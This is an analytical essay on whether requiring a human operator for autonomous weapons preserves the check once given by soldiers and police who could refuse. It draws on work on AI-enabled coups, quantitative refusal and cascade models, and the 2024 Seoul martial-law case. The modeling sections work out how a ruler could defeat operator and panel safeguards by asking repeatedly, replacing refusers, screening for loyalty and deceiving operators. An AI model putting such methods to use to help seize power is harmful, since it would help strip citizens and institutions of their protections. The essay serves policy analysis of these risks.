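# Does requiring a human operator preserve the check once provided by soldiers and police who could refuse?

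## The check that enforcers provided and the rule meant to replace it

A state that uses force on its own population relies on enforcers, the soldiers, police officers and other people who physically carry out the force. Rulers have usually needed many of them. Clearing a city square takes people to stand in the line, drive the trucks, hold the roads and guard the prisoners, and any of them can refuse. A mass refusal occurs when so many enforcers refuse, delay or defect that the order fails.

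Machines that find and attack people by themselves could let a ruler do the work of soldiers and police with very few staff. A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal rule that lets such a machine use force only after a human, called the operator, has authorized it. Supporters say the mandate keeps a human conscience between the order and the shot. Critics answer that the old check existed because a ruler needed thousands of people who could each refuse, and that one operator is a poor replacement.

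### Why needing many people limits a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could gradually erode human influence over institutions, argues that a government's security apparatus (its police, intelligence services and armed forces) ties the government to the population in two ways. First, the government cannot do too much harm to the apparatus, or to the part of the population its members come from, because armed people with a grievance can overthrow the government or stand by while somebody else does. Second, members of the apparatus can use their discretion to refuse particular orders, as individuals or as an organization.

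These ties act at different moments. Soldiers refuse an order after it is given, but a ruler's fear of losing the army acts beforehand and may leave no record for historians. A ruler who expects the troops to side with the crowd gives a milder order, or none. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slower effect, citing Charles Tilly's work on how states formed. States that needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers had reason to school them and widen their political rights. Autocracies have a weaker form of the same need, since even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with human beings.

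Machines weaken this check by reducing the number of people an order must pass through. A machine has no relatives in the crowd, and whether it fires depends on how it was built and who controls it. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the reasons states will want AI, since systems under firm control do not build rival power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. This advantage depends on control, so a ruler gains little by replacing soldiers with machines he cannot rely on to obey him.

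### Degrees of refusal, and two places for the human

In open refusal, an enforcer declines the order and his superiors know it. In delay, he obeys in form only. He may set out late, take a longer route, ask for the order in writing, or deliberately fire over people's heads. In defection, he deserts or joins the other side. Troops who stay in barracks and let a government fall are somewhere between delay and defection.

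The first soldier or police officer to refuse an order openly risks punishment. Frightened people can stall instead, because in a large operation a deliberate delay is hard to tell from an ordinary one. An operator at a console can't stall as easily, because he has one visible decision to make and a system that logs his orders can also log how long he took over them.

Much also depends on the role the rule gives the operator. A human in the loop must give permission before the machine acts, while a human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. The difference may be modest for accuracy, but it matters for refusal. Hesitation is the easiest way to refuse, and it blocks the shot only when the operator is in the loop. If an operator on the loop freezes, the shot goes ahead. Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and national security at King's College London, described the shift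 between the two arrangements in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026). He said the debate began with a human in the loop, and as the technology advanced "we've retreated to talking about keeping humans on the loop".

### From essays on robot armies to the debate of 2026

The idea that soldiers' humanity limits their ruler predates AI. *Way I See It*, a column in American Heritage, describes how drill sergeants since Frederick the Great have dreamed of an army that runs like a machine, and how soldiers spoiled that dream by remaining human. Russian soldiers decided they had had enough of the czar, and his dynasty fell.

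In a 2013 talk, the novelist Daniel Suarez opposed "lethal autonomy", the ability of a robot to kill without a human making the decision, because it would concentrate power in few hands. *Near-Term Risk*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong discussing his talk, added that drones obey completely, whereas "humans can throw a revolt". The writer granted that someone like Hitler can still get soldiers to do terrible things, but argued that having to convince them "may play a major role in protecting us".

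One reader objected that soldiers also commit atrocities nobody ordered, such as torture and rape, and that drones would not. A drone's orders and the main steps of its decisions could also be logged permanently, the reader argued, so people should demand accountable drone warfare. Another replied that soldiers who commit such acts see their victims as the enemy, an attitude that is much harder to produce toward their own countrymen. A commenter who had sketched a working drone system doubted that few people would be involved, since building and maintaining the machines would take thousands of people, but conceded that factories might one day produce drones faster than an army can replace soldiers. Those thousands look like a weak substitute for enforcers, because most of them do their work long before the order is given, without knowing what it will be. Maintenance crews are the exception,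 because they could refuse to service a fleet that needs constant upkeep.

*The Deepest Check to Despotism*, an essay by Jason Jordan that a blog excerpted in June 2014, argues that "the personal conscience of a nation's soldiery represents the deepest check to despotism". As evidence, Jordan cites despots' efforts to get around this check. They recruited guards of other peoples or faiths who were loyal to whoever paid them, such as the Swiss Guards whom the Bourbon kings kept on the outskirts of Paris, the Ottoman Janissaries and the Varangian Guard of Byzantium. Jordan considers an army of machines the most sweeping example of the same policy. But he predicts that the state will never allow *fully* autonomous robots, for fear of what they might not do. If he is right, a despot would have no objection to a human in the loop, as long as that person was loyal to him.

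The Libertarian Institute's *Be Grateful That We Still Have Memorial Day* (2017) extended the argument to nonviolent movements. Many of these, from England's Glorious Revolution to the fall of the USSR, succeeded partly because soldiers were unwilling to fight. The article argues that automation strengthens "the man who presses the buttons" against such movements.

These were short pieces, and none of them worked out how a takeover would go. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar did so in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long report from the research organization Forethought that widened the subject from weapons to the whole staff of a state. They argued that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society, and that sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to replace all of them with systems that follow one person. Human reluctance to obey unethical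 or illegal orders, they wrote, "has been a crucial check on power". In one scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which prevails. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal orders, including orders that could make a coup possible.

Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter cannot count on others to join. A plotter who could use machines instead would not need other soldiers, and would not have to automate the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening. Forethought states that this argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. But its report also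 observes that designers already build military AI to follow instructions and leave the human operator responsible for legality. The operator therefore carries a burden that a whole chain of people used to share.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, brought the argument to a much larger audience in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be"; an autocracy equipped with AI would escape those limits. He saw a risk in democracies too, because their safeguards against using the army on their own people, such as the US Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, could fail against tools that need so few people. His main fear about autonomous weapons was "too small a number of 'fingers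 on the button'", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that constitutional protections in the military depend on the idea that "there are humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons may not preserve those protections. Salon quoted the interview while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over limits on military use of Claude. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei repeated that professionally trained humans are more likely than a drone army to object to unlawful orders. He called for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, by police as well as soldiers, and for some legal authority over an "off switch".

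Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to shape regulation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Whether or not the charge is fair, it does not refute the argument about soldiers and police refusing orders, which bloggers were making years before Anthropic existed.

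Amodei worried in the interview that no human would be there to disobey, and in the January essay that there would be too few. Requiring a single human operator addresses only the first worry.

### What the mandate keeps

Even so, the mandate preserves much of the check, because someone can still refuse. While the machine waits for approval, one operator's refusal stops the shot, at least until a superior finds a replacement. Finding one takes time and reveals the secret to another person.

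Requiring a human operator also keeps someone whom a court can punish. Payne told Salon that nobody can really hold an AI system accountable because it is not a person. Liability seems to deter soldiers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also told Salon that troops are unlikely to use a weapon if they think it will get them into trouble. An operator who suspects that the regime may not last has reason to worry about being put on trial later.

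A log can show when an order arrived, but the operator can also testify about who telephoned, what they knew and what they threatened.

Read strictly, the mandate might even restore some of the old numbers of people. If every use of force needs its own approval, a large operation needs either many operators or a long time, but it needs neither if one approval covers a mission by a thousand drones. The check also depends on the operator's freedom to refuse. Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, an opinion piece, supports a US bill that would require meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and also favors protection for service members whose conscience forbids them to deploy such weapons. Without some protection of that kind, an operator can refuse only by accepting punishment.

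Officials mostly support keeping a human in the loop for reasons other than the operator's ability to refuse. An essay in War Room (2025), an Army War College publication, traces US policy to a belief that human intuition does something machines cannot, and calls that belief a mistake. If the essay is right and machines come to judge better than people, a mandate that lawmakers justified by accuracy loses its basis. The argument that a human operator can refuse orders would still hold, because an accurate machine is more dangerous in a tyrant's hands than an inaccurate one.

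### One person is not an army

The objection to the mandate is that a ruler may need only one person from the willing pool, meaning the people who are eligible to be operators and would carry out a given order. A ruler who needs an army fails if most of it would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, but a ruler who needs one operator can look for an exception. Selection, which means choosing enforcers or operators for their loyalty and replacing those who refuse, was expensive for Jordan's despots, who had to recruit, pay and house whole corps of outsiders. It is much easier when only a handful of consoles need operators. The operator also doesn't see other people hesitating, which made refusal easier in the ranks.

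A defender of the mandate can fairly reply that the old check sometimes failed. If a few battalions, carefully chosen by the plotters, were sometimes enough for a coup, then one operator should be compared with those battalions. The difference is smaller than the slogan suggests, but it is still hundreds or thousands of people.

A sceptic doubts that there was much of a check to lose. On this view, soldiers mostly refuse orders that their commanders would not have given anyway, because generals and privates grow up in the same country, learn the same rules about lawful orders and object to roughly the same things. Where generals have come to accept shooting at crowds, propaganda and promotion have usually led the ranks to accept it too. Refusal would then decide the outcome only when commanders want something that their troops will not do, and replacing troops with machines would make a difference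 only in those cases.

But a leader who has broken with the norms of his own officers is the situation that worries people. The rarity of refusal is also weak evidence against the check, because a ruler who foresees a mutiny avoids giving the order that would provoke it. The refusals on record may be largely the ones that rulers failed to foresee. None of this shows how strong the check was. Believers in the check picked the czar's army and the last days of the USSR as examples because those cases support their view, but there are also massacres in which the soldiers obeyed. Better evidence comes from cases where somebody gave the order and the record shows who obeyed, how slowly, and what the ruler did next.

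Such cases bear on who picks the operator. If the ruler does, even a tiny pool of willing people can be enough.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and expects safeguards to last longer when other powerful parties would lose by giving them up. A rule is entrenched if it is harder to repeal than an ordinary law or order. A human-operator mandate that exists only as a department's internal policy is not entrenched.

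Multi-person authorization, a rule that a stated number of people must each consent before anyone uses force, would come closest to the old arrangement. In one design that Forethought floats, several people approve the orders of any large group of autonomous weapons, and more people approve larger changes of objective. Such a rule is easy enough to write, but it is less clear that a government would bind its own weapons with it or leave it in force during an emergency.

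## How many refusals stop an order: a model with numbers

A simple model can show when a single operator is a weaker or stronger check than a large force. Its numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the logic.

Suppose a share q of the people who might receive an order would refuse it, and each decides independently. q is low for a mildly objectionable order and high for a grave one, such as firing on a peaceful crowd. Suppose also that a ruler sends 1,000 enforcers and needs at least 700 to comply, so the order fails if more than 300 refuse.

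At q = 0.2 about 200 people refuse, usually give or take a dozen or so, and the order almost always succeeds. At q = 0.35 about 350 refuse, and the order succeeds roughly one time in 2,000. The chance of success falls from about 92% at q = 0.28 to about 9% at q = 0.32. Individual differences average out in a large group, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether q is above or below about 0.3.

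If machines do the work and one operator must authorize it, and the ruler asks him once and accepts his answer, he blocks the order 20% of the time at q = 0.2 and 35% at q = 0.35. He is therefore a stronger check than the large force on mildly objectionable orders, which the force would carry out despite 200 refusals, but a weaker check on grave orders, which the force would almost certainly block. Defenders of the mandate can fairly claim the first result, since none of the 1,000 enforcers had a veto.

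The refusal rate above which many enforcers are a stronger check than a lone operator depends on how many people the order needs. Clearing a capital city needs many. Svolik (2012) points out in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and internal security agencies lack the personnel to suppress an uprising of several tens of thousands, so dictators fall back on soldiers. A coup may need only a few battalions. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, explains why a tenth of a military can be enough. The plotters seize key buildings and announce on the radio that the army is behind them, and the other soldiers, who cannot tell what their colleagues think, do nothing. If 100 of the 1,000 enforcers were enough, the order would fail only when about 900 refused, and a lone operator would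 be the stronger check at almost any lower refusal rate.

### Asking until somebody agrees

Most rulers would ask someone else after one refusal. If a ruler can ask up to k people, and each refuses independently with probability q, then all k refuse with probability q^k. His chance of finding a willing operator is therefore 1 − q^k.

At q = 0.2, a second try raises the ruler's chance of finding a willing operator from 80% to 96%. The operator's advantage on mildly objectionable orders therefore depends on a rule that makes his refusal final. If an order is so grave that 95% of people would refuse it, a ruler who can ask sixty operators has about a 95% chance of finding a willing one, and on average he needs to ask only twenty. To find 700 willing enforcers for the same order, he would have to ask about 14,000 people.

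At ten minutes each, sixty requests still take him ten hours, and by the end as many as 59 people know about an order they refused to carry out. This delay could matter in an emergency that lasts one night, but it hardly matters in a campaign of repression that lasts for months.

### Panels

Multi-person authorization makes the search harder. If twelve people drawn at random must all consent, and each refuses with probability q = 0.35, only about 0.6% of orders pass (0.65^12). But requiring unanimity also blocks orders that almost nobody minds. If one person in fifty objects to a routine order (q = 0.02), the panel blocks it about 21.5% of the time. A police force that lost a fifth of its routine operations this way would soon ask lawmakers for exemptions.

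A larger panel with a lower consent threshold mostly avoids that problem. If 75 of 100 people must consent, about 2% of orders pass at q = 0.35 and almost 100% pass at q = 0.02. But at intermediate values of q, this panel blocks far fewer orders than the panel of twelve. At q = 0.2, it passes about 91% of orders, compared with only 7% for the panel of twelve. The panel of 100 works much like the old force, switching from passing most orders to blocking most of them when q is near one quarter.

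| Chance that the order goes ahead | q = 0.02 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.35 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 1,000 enforcers must comply | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.05% | almost 0 |
| One operator, asked once | 98% | 80% | 65% | 5% |
| One operator, up to 60 tries | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |
| Twelve people, all must consent | 78.5% | 7% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 75 consents from 100 people | almost 100% | 91% | 2% | almost 0 |

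The figures for panels hold only if the ruler draws a single panel. If he could dismiss a panel and draw another, he would have a 29% chance of getting an order with q = 0.35 past a panel of twelve within sixty draws. If he could replace only the members who refused, he would fill all twelve seats after asking about 18 people on average. Adding members to a panel therefore adds little protection if the law lets him keep replacing them.

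### Selection and the willing pool

So far the ruler has asked people at random, but he can also choose whom to ask. Suppose 100,000 people are eligible to serve as operators. At q = 0.95, the willing pool for an order is 5,000 people. Suppose also that 2% of those eligible, or 2,000 people, are so loyal that they would carry out any order.

The ruler can then use loyalists alone to satisfy any rule that needs no more than 2,000 people. Such rules include the single operator, the unanimous twelve and the panel of 100. The table doesn't apply to them because q is zero for loyalists. If each loyalist authorizes the work of 100 machines, together they run 200,000.

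Loyalists could also have filled the force of 1,000 enforcers, but not a force large enough to control a whole country. An honest random draw almost completely prevents selection for loyalty, so it matters a great deal who runs the draw. The chance that all twelve members of a random panel come from the loyal 2% is less than one in a billion billion.

The operators themselves may not need to be loyal. The political scientist Heather Roff warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that autocrats would want autonomous weapons for use at home. A reader replied that remotely operated riot-control robots, a nearer prospect, would serve much the same purpose. Their operators could be fewer than riot police, more closely supervised through digital records, and concentrated in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators.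 The loyal 2% would then be the guards.

### When refusals spread

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the model, because soldiers in a line can see one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard description of such situations. A person's threshold is the share of the group he must see act before he acts himself, so someone with a threshold of zero acts even if no one else has. Granovetter wrote mostly about riots, but he meant the model for any choice between two options whose consequences depend on how many others choose the same. Refusing an order fits, since a superior can punish one refuser more easily than fifty.

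Suppose a unit has 100 soldiers, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before he does. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses, the soldier with threshold 1 follows, those two bring in a third, and eventually all 100 refuse. If the second soldier's threshold is 2 instead of 1, nobody follows the first, and the order goes ahead with 99 people, even though the two units hold almost identical opinions. Granovetter found the same jump in a smoother case, where thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. As their spread widens, the number who act rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

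A lone operator cannot see anyone else refuse, so he will refuse only if his threshold is zero. If thresholds in a large population are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, one person in 100 has a threshold of zero, and a randomly chosen operator blocks the order 1% of the time. Granovetter calculated what happens when groups of 100 are drawn at random from such a population. About 37% of them contain nobody with a threshold of zero, so nobody acts, and another 14% stop after one person. By the same kind of arithmetic, more than 30 people refuse in about 13% of groups, which is enough to stop an order that needs 70 of the 100. If everybody decided independently with q = 0.01, this would practically never happen.

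Cascades can therefore reverse the model's first result, in which the lone operator looked like the stronger check on an order that few people would refuse unprompted. Once refusals can spread, the group may be the stronger check on such orders too. In this example, it has a 13% chance of stopping the order, compared with 1% for the lone operator.

An even spread of thresholds is a special case, though, and cascades often fail. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) shows that when one person acts first in a conformist population, too few people have thresholds low enough to follow, and the cascade stops at the start. One person can still sometimes recruit a large share of the group, according to *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026), but the probability may be extremely small. Most thresholds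 in a disciplined army are presumably high, so a single soldier who refuses usually ends up alone.

Unlike the people in Granovetter's crowd, members of real units also know one another. He accounted for this by counting friends more heavily than strangers. For example, a man with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people have acted, including 15 of his 20 friends. If he counts each friend twice, he perceives that 52.5% have acted, so he joins. But friendships do not always help action spread. When Granovetter's colleagues added them to the evenly spread group, the most common result for most settings was that only the first person acted.

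The exact gap between one threshold and the next probably matters less in practice than in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome more predictable, because it becomes less sensitive to small changes in a group's composition. A soldier who hesitates for his own reasons can keep refusals spreading where a threshold is missing. Even so, a ruler who knows the average opinion in his army does not know how it will behave, and he would have much less to guess about with one operator.

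### Why agents obey, and what they can do besides refuse

The model takes q as given. Researchers who study repression ask where q comes from and treat this as an agency problem, in which a ruler depends on people whose interests differ from his and whose effort he cannot fully observe.

*Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, by Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu, is closest to the cascade story. Dragu and Lupu argue that once dissent has become powerful, repression becomes a coordination game among the leader's agents, in which each agent's choice depends on what the others are expected to do. If agents believe that others will not comply, they disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order. They call this the logic of expectations and discuss it alongside two older constraints on repression, fear of punishment and moral norms.

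A lone operator is still subject to the two older constraints, but the logic of expectations no longer applies, because the order doesn't depend on other agents who might refuse. Dragu and Lupu find that this constraint has the greatest potential in regimes between democracy and full autocracy, so replacing a force with one operator could remove the most constraint in those countries.

*Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith 2016) models a regime's opponents and adherents together. Opponents must coordinate to attack the regime, adherents must coordinate to prop it up, and each group's choices affect the other's. Protesters who think the police are wavering have more reason to come out, and a bigger protest gives the police more reason to waver. If a few selected operators run the force, opponents have little reason to expect wavering.

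Soldiers can also do more than refuse. Svolik argues that the weapons and privileges that let them crush the opposition also let them turn on the ruler, a problem he calls the moral hazard of authoritarian repression. A dictator can reduce this risk by keeping the army weak, but is then more exposed to the public. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police, the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, defied an order to help, and President Ben Ali fled in January 2011. At the other extreme, a ruler facing an exceptional mass threat has to give the army whatever it demands. Between these extremes, Svolik describes a form of brinkmanship in which soldiers threaten to intervene and the government tests whether they mean it.

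An operator who can only approve or decline has no such leverage. His refusal blocks one attempt, but he cannot turn the machines against the ruler. A mandate that gives operators only this power preserves the right to refuse but removes the threat of revolt that once made the ruler bargain with his army. That threat returns if operators can direct the machines on their own initiative, since 2,000 operators would then command 200,000 machines. A ruler therefore has reason to prefer a system in which they can only approve or decline.

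Operators may also refuse less often than enforcers would. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) models officials who disagree with the regime and fear punishment. They defy orders when they can claim that nobody could have controlled the protest, and data on repression in Russia in 2017 and 2018 support this. An operator whose decisions are logged can't make that excuse, so this section's model probably overstates how often operators refuse by giving them the same q as enforcers.

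Effort matters as much as open refusal. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, model a security service that receives a budget B, secretly spends an amount S on protecting the regime and pockets the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α measures the service's competence. If the regime falls, the service loses a share γ of what it pocketed. Its best choice is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

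or zero if that number is negative. A service that would lose everything with the ruler (γ = 1) still keeps half the budget, because it needs something worth protecting. A perfectly competent service (α = 1) that would lose only half spends nothing on protection at any budget the model allows.

Dragu and Gieczewski point to East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world relative to population. On October 8, 1989, the leadership ordered mass arrests under "Plan X", but local Stasi offices ignored the order, so the size of the force was a poor guide to how many would comply.

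Hidden loyalty is also the main obstacle to selecting loyal operators, a strategy that otherwise works under every change to the model. The 2,000 loyalists can satisfy any small rule whether or not refusals are independent, but the ruler has to find them first. Suppose he has a test that 90% of loyalists and 10% of everybody else pass. It passes 1,800 loyalists and 9,800 others, so fewer than one in six of those who pass are loyal. After three such tests, if their errors are unrelated, 1,458 loyalists and 98 others remain, and about 94% of the group is loyal. Earlier orders could serve as tests. A ruler who wants reliable operators for a massacre can first order evictions and beatings, then keep the operators who did not object.

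A ruler can also take the shortcut of choosing people by origin. Svolik notes that Saddam Hussein staffed his security services overwhelmingly from his home town of Tikrit, Qaddafi gave sensitive posts to relatives, and the Assads favored fellow Alawis. Alawi officers may fear that they will fall with the regime, which puts them close to γ = 1 in Dragu and Gieczewski's terms.

Choosing people for loyalty used to mean accepting less competence. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* describes a choice between a personally loyal army, which protects the dictator from coups, and a professional one, which represses outside threats more efficiently. The loss of competence should shrink when the machine supplies most of the skill and the operator only has to consent.

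## Seoul, December 2024: an order that many people carried out slowly

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to stop the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, from working. Its members met anyway and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. Yoon agreed to end it before dawn. Nobody died, and officers who took part have since testified about who gave which order and when.

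### The orders

The opposition majority in the National Assembly had been impeaching President Yoon's officials and cutting his budget. Under the constitution, a majority of the 300 members can require the president to lift martial law, so to keep it in force he had to stop 151 of them from gathering. The trial court that convicted him of insurrection found that he decided on December 1 to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary, according to the judges' summary in Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life*. His defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, read Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, the names of 14 people to arrest. Yeo's teams understood that they should first seize the Assembly's speaker and the leaders of the two main parties, including Yoon's own.

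The Defense Ministry told parliament that 1,191 soldiers took part, according to Asia Business Daily's *More than 1,000 Soldiers Mobilized Under 'Emergency Martial Law'*. Of these, 916 were special forces soldiers from three airborne brigades and the 707th Special Mission Group, and 211 came from the Capital Defense Command, which guards Seoul. About 280 entered the Assembly grounds, 230 of them by helicopter. Asia Business Daily's *Comparing Martial Law and Troop Deployment to the National Assembly in 1980* gives a figure of only 98 soldiers at the Assembly under the martial law of 1980, so a shortage of soldiers does not obviously explain the failure in 2024.

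The police restricted access to the Assembly, eased the restrictions for a while and then blocked access completely. In the Seoul police command room, officers argued over whether Yoon's decree, which banned political activity, bound them. A deputy chief who had passed the bar exam told them that such a decree has legal force in an emergency. According to testimony in Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*, the Seoul police chief, Kim Bong-sik, then took the radio and gave the order himself. Financial News' *Jo Jiho* (2025) reported that the national police chief, Jo Ji-ho, spoke with Yoon six times on a secure line and testified that Yoon told him to arrest every lawmaker climbing over the Assembly wall. Some lawmakers got in by climbing it.

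The soldiers received blunter orders. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to "drag out the people inside". Kim Yong-hyun claimed he had told commanders to remove *yowon* (commandos), not *euiwon* (lawmakers). Kwak replied that no commandos were in the building when Yoon called, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m., Kwak passed the order to Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun of the 1st Airborne Brigade. In Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, Lee recalled being told to break down the door, drag out the lawmakers and cut the electricity if necessary. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, whose 707th Special Mission Unit broke windows to enter the main building, remembered hearing that the number of lawmakers "must not exceed 150", one short of a majority, according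 to Asia Business Daily's *'On-site Command' 707 Special Mission Unit Leader "Ordered to Block Parliament"*.

At about 1 a.m., all 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law.

### The colonel and the bridge

The night's best-known refusal happened in the Capital Defense Command. *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026), an article in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, reconstructs it from testimony. Between 12:32 and 12:36 Yoon called the command's head, Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, three times and told him that four soldiers could carry each lawmaker out. At 12:42 Lee ordered Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led the command's 1st Security Group, to enter the main building and drag the lawmakers out.

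Cho said that he understood. About a minute later he called back and asked Lee to reconsider, saying that his unit could not do this alone and that Lee should talk to the special forces commander. Around then, fifteen of Cho's men climbed the wall into the grounds, but he testified that he never gave them Lee's order. Lee then changed the order so that the special forces would bring the lawmakers out and Cho's men would clear a path through the people blocking the entrance. Cho passed on the new order.

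Fifty more of Cho's soldiers reached the north end of Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly, at 1:04. At about 1:20 Cho phoned their commander, said something was wrong, and ordered the unit to wait nearby and not enter the Assembly. He told prosecutors that he did not know the law but clearly felt he should not carry out Lee's order. He told the Constitutional Court that he had wanted the follow-up units to stay away because "I needed time to think", as Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon's trial* reported.

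I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, a post on a legal scholars' blog, counts Cho among the "hidden heroes of that night", and he received a state medal in September 2025. In August 2026 a team of special prosecutors led by Kwon Chang-young charged him with playing an important part in the insurrection. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *"서강대교 넘지 말라"했던 '무죄' 조성현···종합특검선 "불법계엄 알고도 국회에 병력" 기소*, investigators found that when the commander at the bridge asked what the mission was, Cho first answered that they had to drag out everyone inside, then reversed himself about 20 minutes later. The prosecutors believe that he changed sides because the Assembly had voted. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reported that the prosecutors also have evidence that he told units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the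 vehicles and take batons.

Cho says in his defense that he thought the call-up was a surprise counterterrorism drill and kept the troops at the bridge as a deliberately passive way of avoiding the mission, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. On either account, he accepted an order, questioned it, carried out a milder version and then stopped, within 40 minutes.

### Reluctance, confusion, planning and crowds

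Cho's order at the bridge cannot explain the vote, because he gave it after the vote took place at about 1 a.m. His earlier stalling may have helped, but only 15 of his men were inside the walls at the time. The order could still have affected what came next, because Yoon did not lift martial law for more than three hours after the vote. Helicopter radio transcripts published in *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) suggest that the army was preparing another flight to the Assembly.

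Poor planning explains part of the failure. The trial judges found the measures "too crude and poorly prepared" to be the product of long planning. They also found that Yoon ordered the troops not to carry live ammunition, and that Kim Yong-hyun too tried to limit the use of force. Some of the restraint that looks like reluctance among the soldiers was therefore the policy of the men giving the orders. Colonel Kim of the 707th said that his soldiers acted only defensively, felt disgusted with themselves, and in some cases apologized to citizens, according to Asia Business Daily's *'On-Site Command' 707 Special Mission Unit Chief "Felt Humiliated Fighting with Citizens"*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and soldiers who were forbidden to hurt anyone would have behaved in much the same way as soldiers who did not want to.

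The judges found that Kim Yong-hyun hid the full plan from some commanders, partly because he feared resistance, and gave instructions in hints. Before the declaration, Lee Jin-woo had told Cho to treat the call-up as a drill. The deception got troops moving who might have balked if they had known the truth, but it also caused confusion, because they arrived without a clear mission. So some of the bad planning resulted from needing many people to take part.

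*How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*, by Choe Sang-Hun in The Boston Globe, gives more weight to the crowd. He writes that the troops, who had grown up with films and novels about past military rule, hesitated when angry citizens blocked them with their bare hands, which gave lawmakers time to gather. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the protesters and the lawmakers who got around the barriers.

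Troops also went to the National Election Commission that night, where no legislators were gathering and no crowd like the one at the Assembly stood in their way. Yoon suspected election fraud, and the trial judges found that the plan was to secure and analyze the commission's servers and interrogate its staff. The troops who arrived did only part of that. They restricted access, took the phones of the staff on duty and filmed the computer systems, all without a warrant. Korean media have widely reported that counterintelligence officers sent to copy or seize the servers deliberately stayed away. If so, some officers held back without a crowd in their way, and the crowd at the Assembly cannot explain all of the night's reluctance. The comparison is rough, since the units and their tasks differed and the Assembly's vote soon overtook the operation.

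The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the verdict, the judges attribute the quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". They did not say how much each contributed, and had no need to, since they mentioned the soldiers only to explain that the quick end of martial law did not make Yoon's violations less serious.

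### What half-obedience cost

In February 2026 the trial court sentenced Yoon to life in prison and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. The appeals court is due to rule on Yoon's case on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against him (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Former prime minister Han Duck-soo has received a 15-year sentence (ABC Color, *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano*, 2026).

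The trial court also severely punished police who had obeyed, sentencing Jo Ji-ho to 12 years and Kim Bong-sik to 10. Mok Hyun-tae, who ran security at the Assembly, received three years even though he had quietly let some lawmakers and officials in. But the judges convicted only people who shared the purpose of paralyzing the Assembly. They acquitted a police officer who had helped with the arrest teams because he might have believed he was following the martial law manual. A ruler could exploit that rule by deceiving an operator, who would then have less reason to fear a trial.

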